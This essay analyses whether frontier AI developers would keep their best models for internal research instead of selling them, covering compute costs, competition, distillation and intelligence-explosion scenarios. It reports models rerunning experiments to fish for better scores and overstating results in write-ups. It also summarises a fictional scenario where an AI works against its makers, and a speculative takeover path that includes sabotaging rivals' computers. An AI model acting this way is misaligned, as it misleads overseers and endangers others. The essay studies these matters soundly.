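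There are good figures for Anthropic's total spending on computing in 2026, but not for how it was split between customers and research. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports from the company's October filing that it spent $5.6 billion on computing in the second quarter and took in $11.6 billion. The amended filing of 2 November added the third quarter, when computing and infrastructure cost $9.9 billion, according to *Anthropic*, a profile by the market research firm Sacra. Sacra cautions that this sum covers more than serving customers, so not all of it is the cost of sales. The 2025 split may also no longer hold.

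Anthropic couldn't move all the chips that serve customers to research. Some of them run Claude for cloud companies' customers, and Epoch AI notes that a developer may not have the operational control to use that capacity for anything else. It estimates that this capacity made up roughly 10 per cent of Anthropic's computing power in 2025. But research can use much of the capacity that can be moved. Epoch AI finds that a model's final training run takes only a small share of research computing, and that frontier companies spend heavily on experiments because they have many plausible ideas to test.

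Unlike in the example, a developer's total computing power can also grow. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for tokens seems to be growing much faster than supply, but the largest developers can take chips from other users. At the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's median estimates, the five largest frontier developers together used computing power equal to about 6.1 million of Nvidia's H100 chips. Nvidia alone had sold the equivalent of more than 13 million. Epoch AI also found that OpenAI and Anthropic have been adding capacity faster than the industry as a whole. For some years, then, the chips for better AI researchers might come from advertising systems and smaller AI companies before any came from Claude's customers.

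SpaceX owns SpaceXAI, which trains frontier models, but it now rents part of its computing power to Anthropic and Google. Forlini reports that Anthropic's deals with SpaceX are worth up to $120.5 billion through 2029. SpaceX apparently thinks it gains more from renting out those chips than from letting its own researchers use them to catch up. This may reflect SpaceXAI's trailing position more than the value of research in general, since a developer in the lead could value the same chips very differently.

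### Sales pay for the chips

The allocation example leaves out where next year's chips come from. Anthropic's revenue rose to $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). Its operating expenses were $17.5 billion, which left an operating loss of $567 million. The company mainly blamed computing power bought on short-term contracts, which costs it significantly more than capacity under its multi-year deals. It could have freed some chips by turning customers away, but it paid the higher price.

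Customers have paid for most of Anthropic's growth. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, points out that the company had raised $141 billion from investors and still had $131 billion of it. Mowshowitz also reads the filing as a plan to have AI improve AI, in which Anthropic warns that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. Sales pay for this research, which reduces the conflict between the two.

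A rough calculation shows how much revenue a developer would lose by moving chips from customers to research. Anthropic took in $1.72 for each dollar it spent on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter. If half of that spending served customers, as at OpenAI in 2025, each dollar spent on serving them brought in $3.44. Moving a dollar's worth of chips to research would then give up $3.44 in revenue, which the developer could have used to rent more chips later. The loss from a small shift would be lower, because the last customers served bring in less than average.

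To include this effect in the example, suppose the developer has no cheap way to raise money, so it counts each dollar of revenue as worth $1.50. The last unit sold is then worth 18 − 0.15x to the developer. With research starting at $18, customers get 40 units instead of 20, and sales stop when research starts at $28 instead of $22. A developer with plenty of willing investors would count each dollar of revenue as worth $1, and would stop selling when research starts at $22.

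As of its amended filing, Anthropic had committed to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure, which gives it a strong reason to care about revenue. According to Sacra, $69.8 billion of this falls due in the 12 months after September 2026 and about $447.5 billion before 2031, with nearly all the rest due by 2045. The total excludes a further $150 billion to $175 billion in estimated computing payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026).

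Four quarters like the third would bring Anthropic $68 billion, about as much as it has committed to spend in the next year alone. But *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) stresses that customers can leave at any time, while Anthropic would still have to pay for the computing power. At the end of September, Anthropic had contracts for $13.8 billion of revenue that it had yet to record, less than a sixtieth of its total spending commitments.

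### Who could fund a developer that stopped selling

Anthropic could meet its commitments from its own cash for a while. It had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and its share sale in November raised $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The total, about $213 billion, slightly overstates what the company has, because existing shareholders planned to sell a few of the shares. Paying the first year's commitments would leave $143 billion. If the company spread the rest of its payments before 2031 evenly, it would pay about $116 billion a year and run out of money around the end of 2028.

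Salaries and the payments outside the $895 billion would bring that date forward. Anthropic could push it back by renting some of its chips to other companies, as SpaceX does, but then it couldn't use those chips for research. Two years is a long time if AI researchers improve very quickly. A developer could rationally take the risk if it expected to have something far more valuable than API access by 2028. If it didn't expect that until 2032, it would need outside funding.

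Investors have covered large losses before. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, cites reported accounts that put OpenAI's 2025 costs at $34 billion and its revenue at $13.07 billion. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI took in about $6 billion from August to December that year and spent $4 billion of it on inference, which left little for research. But OpenAI's investors could see sales grow while they waited for a profit. A developer with Anthropic's third-quarter expenses and no sales would lose up to $70 billion a year, more than three times OpenAI's operating loss.

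New shareholders would have trouble forcing Anthropic to keep selling. The founders' special share can outvote them on most matters, and *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people affected by its conduct and its stated purpose of developing AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Investors can still refuse to put in more money. AP's *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026) reported that the November sale valued the company at $1.5 trillion. If Anthropic gave up its revenue, it would have to persuade investors that its secret uses of AI were worth more than that.

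The developer might persuade them by making money in another way. To replace its sales with financial trading, for example, it would need roughly a third of the trading industry's revenue, by Abramovitch's figures. It would also need chips to run the trading model, though probably far fewer than it uses to serve millions of customers.

The cloud companies that supply the chips are less promising backers, because they also compete with Anthropic. Forlini reports that Anthropic warns in its filing that they could "prioritize their own compute needs". If Anthropic stopped selling, they would lose their share of the sales and gain a secretive rival, so they would have more reason to keep the chips for themselves. Anthropic is arranging its own data centres to reduce this dependence, but Google and Amazon are among the partners that may help finance them. A government could pay for longer than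 any of these companies, presumably in return for some control.

Google and Meta are in a much stronger position because they own enormous numbers of chips and earn their money largely from advertising rather than AI. Either company could keep a model in-house for years without raising outside money. Google would have to weigh that against what Anthropic and its other cloud customers pay for the same chips, while Meta has no cloud business.

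A developer without such a parent could take the less drastic step of keeping its newest model for research and selling the previous one to cover its costs. Running the older model for customers would still use chips, but the revenue would keep investors and suppliers satisfied. Customers would accept this only as long as no rival offered something better.

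## How rivals and copying change the decision to sell

A developer that withholds its best model loses sales to any rival that sells one nearly as good. But close rivals also hold prices down, so those sales may not be very profitable. Whether withholding pays depends on how far behind the rivals are and whether they catch up by copying the models they can buy.

### How competition lowers prices

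Suppose a model can do a job worth $10 to a customer, and running it for that job costs $1, including what the chips could have earned doing something else. A developer with no competitors could charge almost $10. If a second developer has an equally good model, it can win the customer by charging $9, the first can then offer $8, and so on down to $1. Neither will charge less than $1, because it would do better to turn the customer away.

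The cost of training doesn't stop this fall, since the developer has already spent that money whether or not it serves another customer.

Now suppose the second developer's model does the job less well, so that the result is worth only $8. At a price of $1, that model leaves the customer $7 better off. The leader has to match this, so it can charge up to $3, and its lead earns it up to $2 a job above its running cost.

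If the leader withholds its model, it loses that $2 and its customers go to the rival. If only one rival remains, it would have a monopoly and could charge almost $8. With two equally good rivals, the price would stay at $1 and customers would still be $7 better off, so the leader's withdrawal would hardly affect them.

Customers already have alternatives to the leading closed models. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), the best open-weight model in September scored three points below the leading closed one on a capability index and sold at 60 per cent of its price. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that the open-weight models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks behind Anthropic's growth. Anyone with enough chips can run such a model and sell access to it, so competition should keep the price of access close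 to the cost of running the model.

Even so, Anthropic's quarterly revenue grew twelvefold in the year to September 2026, so many customers were willing to pay extra for a slightly better model. This is compatible with the example, because competition limits the leader's markup to the value of the difference between the models, and for some jobs that difference is worth a lot of money. A company that loses thousands of dollars whenever an AI agent makes a mistake will pay a few dollars more for an agent that makes fewer.

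### Kantrowitz's three cases

In July 2026 Alex Kantrowitz, who writes the newsletter Big Technology, argued that a developer's best strategy depends on the size of its lead. If one or two developers are far ahead, they should sell their models at a high markup. If several are level, the models themselves won't earn much, and each developer should sell the best products it can build with them. If a developer is slightly ahead, as Kantrowitz thinks OpenAI and Anthropic are, it may do best to keep its strongest model to itself and use it to build products that competitors can't build with older ones.

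Kantrowitz's advice for a developer with a long lead is the opposite of what the developer-capture argument predicts. The earlier two-firm example supports Kantrowitz, at least when the developer can charge for each use. But a developer that was far ahead could also sell an older model at a high markup and keep the newest for itself.

Kantrowitz's case for withholding a model during a narrow lead relies on today's software companies being weak. They have old products and slow organisations, and they haven't yet made full use of the models they can already buy. Selling them a better model would help them catch up. Kantrowitz concedes that withholding it would probably destroy a developer's API revenue, and considers the idea unlikely but possible.

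A developer with a narrow lead may not keep it long enough to build a product business. Raschka (2026) finds in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that within 64 days of Claude Fable 5.1's release, it was matched by Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Other closed developers are closer still. Epoch AI reported in October that Google's Gemini 4 Argon had tied with Fable 5.1 on Epoch's capability index, while Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place. A developer might write a replacement for Salesforce in two months, but few companies would have moved their sales records to it by then, and competitors could soon use an equally good model to write their own.

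Kantrowitz could reply that a developer that stays three months ahead always has a better model to build with, and that customers who adopt its product may stay after the original advantage has gone. That could work for software that is hard to replace.

But the developer could have the same advantage while selling its model. In the price example, if the leader withholds its model, competing software companies will use the rival's, and the leader's own products will cost $2 less per job to run. If the leader sells them its model for $3 a job, they still pay $2 more than the leader's own running cost, and the leader also earns $2 on every job they win. Withholding is better only if the leader can't charge the full $3, can't spare the chips, or would lose its lead sooner by selling.

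Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, rejected withholding AI in an interview the same week as Kantrowitz's essay. "I want to put that in everyone's hands," he said, and he called the concentration of power with AI "a terrifying thing". In October he told Politico that it would be completely unacceptable for one San Francisco laboratory to control the technology and hand out the benefits, according to Huxiu's Chinese summary of the interview, *Sam Altman专访* (2026).

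Altman's business plan also requires this. *Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年* (龙, in Chinese) reports a podcast interview in which Altman said that OpenAI had tried to do too much and now wanted to sell AI for others to build on, without trying to absorb every start-up. He might have talked differently if he expected OpenAI to earn more by withholding its AI. A developer that intends to sell everything can still have a private lead for a while. For example, Altman told Politico that OpenAI's best unreleased model was far stronger than the best model of any Chinese company.

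### Whether every developer could stop selling

Buyers would have no rival to turn to if all the developers stopped selling at once. A simple game shows how this could happen without the developers agreeing to it. Suppose five developers have equally good models, and each must spend $10 million to start selling access, on things like a team to monitor misuse, software to handle requests, and help manuals. A sole seller would take in $100 million above its running costs. If two or more sell, competition pushes the price down to the running cost and each of them loses its $10 million.

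| One developer's choice | Nobody else sells | Somebody else sells |
|---|---|---|
| Sell | Gains $90 million | Loses $10 million |
| Don't sell | $0 | $0 |

Each of the five developers would most like to be the only seller, but would prefer no sellers to several. If each believes that the others would start selling as soon as it did, all five may stay out of the market.

However, they seem to have little reason to believe this. A developer that enters the market to punish the first seller loses $10 million. It would also have to enter within about five weeks. If the $100 million comes in evenly over a year, the first seller will have recovered its set-up cost by then, and will profit from selling no matter what the others do.

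The five might instead choose once, without knowing what the others will do. In one equilibrium, each sells with a probability of about 44 per cent. Each then has a 10 per cent chance that the other four all stay out. A 10 per cent chance of $100 million exactly covers the set-up cost, so selling and not selling are equally good. All five stay out only about 6 per cent of the time.

The game's assumptions also make a market with no sellers look more likely than it is. A basic service might cost far less than $10 million to set up, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have already paid for theirs. Customers don't all switch as soon as an equally good model appears, so the first seller can keep an advantage, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT even after Claude became as good or better. Developers also need revenue eventually. It is rare in any industry for no company to offer a service that one company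 could sell at a profit.

Developers would be more likely to keep their models off the market if each earned a lot by using its own while none were for sale. A developer making $200 million a year that way wouldn't give it up to earn $100 million from sales. But five developers using similar models for the same trades would already have competed away much of that profit.

### How selling access helps rivals copy

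Selling access lets rivals distil the model, a drawback the price example left out. To do this, a rival sends the model many questions and tasks, records the answers, throws out the bad ones, and trains its own model to produce answers like the rest. If the rival can get the stronger model to write out its reasoning, it can train on that too. The rival still needs chips and a reasonably good model to start from.

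Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accuses three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of training their models on Claude's outputs without permission. Anthropic counted over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That is an average of fewer than 700 per account, so many of the accounts could probably have passed for ordinary customers. Anthropic doesn't object to distillation itself, which developers routinely use to make smaller and cheaper versions of their own models.

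Copying on this scale is cheap compared with training. If each answer were 1,000 tokens long, 16 million answers would cost $640,000 at Fable 5.2's current output price, while Anthropic reportedly spent $4.1 billion on training in 2025. A developer that charges by the token collects only a small part of what the copier gains, as with the drug company that designs a single molecule.

In September 2026, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) accused Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI as well as the three companies Anthropic had accused. According to the US agencies, the six companies extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They bought access through resellers that hid where the requests came from, and shared premium subscriptions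 among teams of developers. Moonshot allegedly used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3.

Like Anthropic, the agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate technique. They object to the scale of the copying, the disguised access and the violations of the terms of use.

The share of China's progress that comes from distillation matters more to the decision to sell. The agencies call distillation the "critical core" of the six companies' development. Just Security makes the weaker claim that engineering alone doesn't explain China's apparent gains in efficiency. Big Technology's podcast also discusses talent, specialisation, open-source collaboration and fierce competition as reasons Chinese developers caught up.

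The agencies infer the importance of distillation from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. This is weak evidence, because a company can collect billions of tokens and still owe most of its progress to its own engineers. Some details are also wrong. The advisory lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But Epoch AI dates the release of GPT-5 to August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to September 2025, months after R1 came out.

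Cybersecurity provides some indirect evidence, because developers restrict what their models will answer about it, which gives rivals less to copy. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds a longer lag there than Epoch AI has found for general capability. But Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about seven months in reasoning about the assembly of IKEA furniture, which developers have no reason to restrict. Open-weight developers may put less effort into some skills than others.

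A developer can try to stop distillation without withholding its model from everyone. The agencies recommend watching for suspicious patterns of use, sharing information between companies, and subtly altering the answers given to suspected copiers. Altering answers could hurt honest customers whose requests look suspicious. Selling only finished products that run on the model wouldn't stop distillation either, since the agencies list Claude Code among the sources that MiniMax distilled.

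Stratechery suggests that limiting access to Claude Mythos Preview benefited Anthropic in part by preventing distillation, in which others train their own models on its outputs. Without distillation, open-weight models would be weaker, which would help Anthropic keep its prices up. Chips would also be less useful to everyone who runs those models, so Anthropic could get more chips on better terms.

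Altman is less worried about distillation, and said on the podcast that it wasn't among their ten biggest concerns. Altman argued that a modest profit on trillions of dollars of revenue would be enough to pay for training. OpenAI would have to grow enormously to reach that scale, since its revenue in 2025 was about $13 billion.

### How far behind the open-weight models are

Raschka's comparison is the most recent. For each open-weight model, Raschka counts the days from when a publicly available closed model first scored at least as well to when the open model's weights became public. Major open-weight releases have mostly been two to six months behind. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score of 337, which Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Fable 5.2 led with 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

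The lag for Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days when its weights came out on 4 November. The lag grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears, so measurements differ partly because people make them at different times.

| Published | Source | What it compares | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | General capability | About 3 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | General capability | 4 months |
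| September 2026 | Mozilla | Length of tasks a model can complete | About 4.4 months |
| October 2026 | Barry | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months |
| December 2026 | Raschka | General capability | 93 days |

These figures may be too low. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on public and private tests, and finds that the public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. On that basis, the true lag of Kimi K3.1 Pro would be closer to six months. Part of the difference might be spurious, though, because private testers often use open-weight models hosted by outside companies, which sometimes run them badly.

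Raschka also points out that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Customers can ignore this because they can't buy those models. But a developer's decision to withhold a model depends on how soon its rivals will have one as good, and some of them have private models too.

### What a short lead is worth

A lead of three to six months over open-weight models limits what a developer can earn by charging monopoly prices. The developer can keep its markup high only until an equally good open-weight model arrives, and customers can put off less urgent work until then. It has to recover the cost of each new model within those months, or from whatever smaller advantage it has afterwards.

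A developer that withholds its model faces the same deadline, because its advantage in trading or software also shrinks when competitors get something as good. But withholding could push the deadline back, because rivals would have no answers to copy. Suppose selling a new model would add $100 million a month to the developer's profit until rivals matched it three months later, for a total of $300 million. If withholding the model delayed rivals to six months, it would be more profitable than selling if it raised the developer's earnings from its own use of the model by more than $50 million a month. If rivals relied mostly on their own research and would take only four months, withholding would have to raise those earnings by more than $75 million a month.

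A developer that stopped selling alone might gain no delay. The Chinese companies allegedly distilled models from four American developers, so if Anthropic stopped selling, they could still train on the outputs of GPT, Gemini and Grok. Withholding would then have to add the full $100 million a month.

A developer with a short lead would usually do better to sell, unless it had a very profitable use for the model that selling would spoil. This assumes rivals keep catching up, which they might not do if the leading developer's AI made that developer's research much faster than theirs.

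## Whether one developer could get far enough ahead to stop needing customers

A lead of a few months would matter much more if AI did the research. The developer with the best AI researchers could improve its models faster than anyone else, use the improved models as its next researchers, and leave behind rivals that had once been close. Rapid AI progress caused by AI systems doing AI research is usually called an "intelligence explosion", a term the statistician I. J. Good coined in 1965. A developer that went through one alone might no longer need anyone else's money.

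The best-known account of where this could lead is *Superintelligence* (2014) by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. He uses the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all others. A monopoly gives its holder far less power. Google, for example, has dominated web search for two decades but has still needed advertisers, electricity companies and courts.

Bostrom thinks that whether anyone gets such an advantage depends mostly on how long it takes to go from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. If it takes days, the first project to start will probably finish before another begins, but if it takes decades, rivals can catch up. A transition lasting months or years could go either way. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb four years after the United States did, and a project with a lead that long would complete a transition of a few months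 before its rivals did. The United States didn't come to dominate the world in those four years, but it didn't try to.

### Whether a leading project would trade

The economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, argued about this in 2008 on the blog Overcoming Bias. Yudkowsky thought that intelligence depends on a few deep insights and that an AI able to improve its own design would use each improvement to find the next. It would have little use for other projects' work, partly because components built for one AI design wouldn't fit another. The leading project would then outgrow the rest of the world instead of trading with it.

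Hanson expected AI to improve as most technology does, through many modest innovations by different people in different places. No company, city or country makes more than a small part of the tools and knowledge it uses. A project that refused to trade would have to match the rest of the world's progress by itself, while one that bought, sold and borrowed would overtake it. Britain grew rich by industrialising first, but other countries bought its machines, copied its methods and caught up.

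A standard result in economics supports Hanson. Even a producer that is better at everything gains from trade if it is much better at some things than at others. An AI project might be able to write 1,000 programs or make 10 chips a day, while an outside company could write one program or make one chip. The project would have to give up 100 programs to make each chip. If it instead traded the outside company two programs for a chip, both would be better off.

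But the project in this example sells programs and keeps the AI that writes them. Hanson's argument gives a leading developer a reason to keep dealing with the outside world, but it doesn't show that the developer would sell access to its best model. The argument also assumes that the developer can't seize the chips.

So far, AI development has looked more like Hanson's picture in that nobody has built a frontier model in isolation. Anthropic, for example, has had to promise other companies hundreds of billions of dollars for computing power. But development has looked more like Yudkowsky's picture in that a handful of general models now do work that Hanson expected to need many specialised systems.

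### How a short lead could become a large gap

The argument that one developer could get far ahead begins with AI taking over AI research, which includes thinking of ideas, writing code, running experiments and interpreting the results. Speeding up only one of these has a limited effect. If a project takes 16 days, half of them spent coding, and AI makes the coding eight times faster, the project still takes nine days, and even instant coding would only reduce that to eight.

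Experiments are a likely bottleneck because they use chips and take time. A Normal Tech post about the limits of AI agents lists computing power and real-world data collection among the things that could slow progress. It adds that other bottlenecks may be invisible because nothing has run into them yet.

Each increase in research speed must also lead to further increases. Suppose that an AI researcher finds an improvement that saves a month of work, that this helps it find another that saves half a month, and that each later improvement saves half as much as the one before. However long this continues, the total saving never exceeds two months. An explosion requires each improvement to lead to another at least as large. This gets harder as research continues, because researchers tend to make the easiest discoveries first. Extra AI researchers also need chips that would otherwise run experiments.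 A developer can order more chips, but new chip factories take years to build.

If research speeds up, a lead of a few months can become a large lead in capability. Suppose a developer is three months ahead of a rival whose research will speed up in exactly the same way three months later. At the ordinary pace of research, the leader's model is ahead by three months of progress. If the leader's research has run at ten times that pace for three months and the rival's hasn't yet sped up, the gap is 30 months of ordinary progress.

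| Pace of research during the acceleration | How long it lasts | Largest gap, in months of ordinary progress |
|---|---|---|
| No acceleration | – | 3 |
| Twice the ordinary pace | One year | 6 |
| Ten times the ordinary pace | One month | 12 |
| Ten times the ordinary pace | One year | 30 |

The gap is temporary in every case. In the last row, it grows to 30 months by the third month, stays there until the leader's acceleration ends, and is back to three months by the fifteenth month. The leader would have about a year to do something lasting with its advantage.

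Theft could keep the leader from pulling further ahead. If the rival stole the leader's model at the start and had enough chips to run it, both would work at ten times the ordinary pace. The rival would still be three months of ordinary progress behind, but it could now make that much progress in nine days.

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), an unfinished research note on whether the first AGI project could end up ruling the world, says the outcome depends on the speed, duration and concentration of the explosion. Speed and duration correspond to the first two columns of the table. Concentration is the extent to which a project can go through the explosion without relying on outsiders. Frontier developers currently rely heavily on outsiders, including chip designers, chip factories and, for the most part, other companies' data centres, any of which could also supply a competitor.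 Forethought says that nobody knows how fast, long or concentrated an explosion would be, but that the evidence can't rule out one that is extreme in all three respects.

The developer would then have to turn its better model into wealth or power. In a list it calls speculative, Forethought suggests that a project with superintelligence might automate over 99 per cent of the economy, quickly build an army, disarm other countries without bloodshed, or stop anyone else from developing superintelligence. Automating the economy and building an army would take factories, raw materials and land, and the sellers would notice the orders. Sabotaging a rival's computers would take only software, so a developer worried about losing its lead might be able to do it much sooner.

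Until its own factories were running, the developer would also have to pay its suppliers. It could get the money by trading shares or selling software. It would then still have customers, though none of them would use its best model.

### OpenBrain, a fictional example

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues published in April 2025, follows these steps month by month at OpenBrain, a fictional American company whose competitors are three to nine months behind. OpenBrain's public model, Agent-0, took about 50 times as much computation to train as GPT-4, and the company's new data centres will soon allow ten times more than that. OpenBrain concentrates on AI that can speed up AI research, hoping to beat both China and its American rivals.

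OpenBrain first uses Agent-1 internally while selling Agent-0. When competitors' models catch up with Agent-0 in early 2026, it puts Agent-1 on sale. By January 2027, Agent-2 has tripled the pace at which OpenBrain improves its methods, but the company keeps it in-house, officially because it is dangerous but also because OpenBrain wants it for research. OpenBrain starts using Agent-3 in March and releases a smaller, cheaper version to the public in July.

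In the AI 2027 scenario, 300,000 copies of Agent-4, the leading developer's AI, are working at about 50 times human speed by September 2027. They supply as much labour as 15 million people, but AI research speeds up only about 50-fold because the copies have to wait for computing power to run their experiments.

OpenBrain doesn't keep sole control of its most advanced AI for long. Chinese spies steal Agent-2 in February 2027, after which the US government becomes involved in the company's security. In October, the press learns that Agent-4 may be working against its makers, and government officials join the company's managers on a committee that oversees the project. Throughout, OpenBrain keeps selling models that are months behind its best, which brings in money while giving up little of its lead.

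The authors have changed their forecasts several times. Kokotajlo already thought 2028 was more likely than 2027 when the scenario came out. In December 2025 the group published a new model that predicted the full automation of coding about three years later than its earlier model, mainly because the group now expected AI to speed up research less before that point. In the spring of 2026 they moved their dates earlier.

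Recent evidence suggests that the December revision went too far. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (November 2026), Mowshowitz judged that AI's speedup of research was several months ahead of the original scenario. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors.) The scenario has been less accurate about concentration. It has one company clearly ahead by late 2026, but in October Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were nearly level on Epoch AI's capability index. One company could have a larger lead privately, since the index can't cover models that nobody outside the company has tested.

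### How much AI speeds up research now

The closest look inside a frontier developer is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR's staff spent 11 weeks reviewing Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its previous pace. They were confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the speed-up, and tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of it to help from AI.

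Lorica reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. At double the old pace, the three-month lead in the example would equal six months of ordinary progress, and the range of estimates would put it between about three and nine months. A gap of that size would help Anthropic's sales, but it would fall far short of a decisive strategic advantage.

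Progress may accelerate beyond the doubling. Mowshowitz reports that METR observed no bottleneck or strong diminishing return that would prevent this. But readers can't check the finding, because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, along with most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR quotes Anthropic as saying it removed confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic evidently believes that part of its lead consists of methods rivals could use if they knew about them. Rivals could learn these methods by hiring employees who know them.

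In June, Anthropic said that Claude wrote over 80 per cent of the code added to the company's software, and that its engineers were shipping about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025 (Fortune, 2026). That increase has come with only about twice the progress, as one would expect if research depends heavily on things other than coding.

### What AI researchers can't yet do alone

Speeding up human researchers is easier than replacing them. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI asked models to invent a new way of improving an already trained model. Epoch AI compared the results with SDPO, a recent human invention in which a model teaches itself from its own mistakes. Neither GPT-5.6 Sol nor Claude Fable 5 had seen the SDPO paper. Each got 3,000 hours of AI chip time and had to do the whole project, from ideas to final analysis.

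GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35 per cent of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, but its method made training so much slower that the figure fell to 15 per cent when Epoch AI compared results after similar amounts of time. Fable 5's method brought no improvement, although its write-up claimed one. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until they got a better score by chance, and Fable 5 described its own reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Neither write-up properly disclosed this, so a human would have to check everything the models reported.

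GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 didn't match the SDPO paper's result, even though they had probably seen the paper during training. Owen and Bye conclude that carrying out ideas is a bottleneck, as well as coming up with them. But this was only one task, with a budget of thousands of dollars, and Owen and Bye expect newer models to keep improving quickly.

In a similar test in July 2026, Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the central questions from two unpublished papers submitted to a leading AI conference. According to MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026), the agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. They completed the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the questions. The original researchers scored the agents' papers two and one out of six, both clear rejections. The agents misjudged what was good enough to publish, struggled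 to abandon failed approaches, and responded unimaginatively to flaws in their research designs.

AI does much better when a computer can score every attempt. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* describes a contest to train a small image-recognition model as fast as possible. Fable set a record by introducing new ideas, whereas the older Opus 4.8 and GPT 5.5 mostly made small changes such as shortening the training schedule.

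METR's tests show the same divide. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, updated the group's measure of how long a task AI can complete. That length had been doubling about every four months. The researchers also asked models to design new tests of AI. METR's staff considered none of these tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

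A developer can therefore double its pace with AI that would fail as an independent scientist, because its employees still choose the questions and check the answers. It is doubtful that the pace could reach ten times the old one without better judgement from the AI, because people would eventually have more results than they had time to check. But training can improve judgement too, and even a modest success rate might be enough for a company that can run thousands of projects and easily spot the good ones.

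### Closing the loop

Frontier developers are trying to automate the rest of the work. Anthropic plans to have AI improve AI, which Mowshowitz calls "closing the loop". Its share filing warns that it would otherwise lose to rivals, which makes sense only if it expects those rivals to close the loop too. The filing is therefore better evidence that developers expect research to speed up than that one of them expects to close the loop alone.

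*How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) discusses a July letter in which more than 1,300 people at frontier companies said that full automation was close. They asked the US government to build the capacity to control its pace through international agreement. Anthropic has called for an industry-wide pause, but by Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, it won't slow down alone.

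A company about to close the self-improvement loop might prefer to have fewer outsiders involved. R&D World reports that Altman has said the faster self-improvement looks likely to be, the more OpenAI might gain by delaying a sale of shares to the public, because "there might be good reasons to be a private company during that time". Anthropic went ahead with its own public share sale in November. That could mean it expects to need investors and customers for years, or that it wanted the cash while it closes the loop.

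Anthropic's cash could cover its computing commitments until roughly the end of 2028 without any sales. Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated Anthropic's internal data and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly do nearly all of it by the end of that year. If Todd is right, Anthropic could stop selling now and still have enough money for another year when its research was almost fully automated. But the extrapolation assumes that Claude's judgement will improve as steadily as its coding has, and the experiments of 2026 give little reason to be confident of that.

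### Selling to a rival's researchers

Selling an AI researcher to competitors would have much the same effect as letting them steal it. In the earlier example, if the leader sells its model to the rival, both work at ten times the ordinary pace and the leader's advantage shrinks to nine days. Buying access is also faster than distillation, because the rival can put the AI researcher to work immediately instead of first training a model of its own.

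The leader could forbid customers in its contracts from using its models to build competing ones. OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict this already, and in August 2025 Wired reported that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to Claude for breaking its terms. Such a ban works best against a well-known company that signs up under its own name. It did much less to stop the Chinese developers that allegedly used Claude through thousands of fraudulent accounts.

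Screening requests would also be difficult. A rival's request for help with a slow training program would look much like a request from a bank building a fraud detector or a university teaching a course. If the seller refused all work on machine learning, it would lose many honest customers, and a determined rival could still get help by splitting its project into pieces that looked like ordinary programming.

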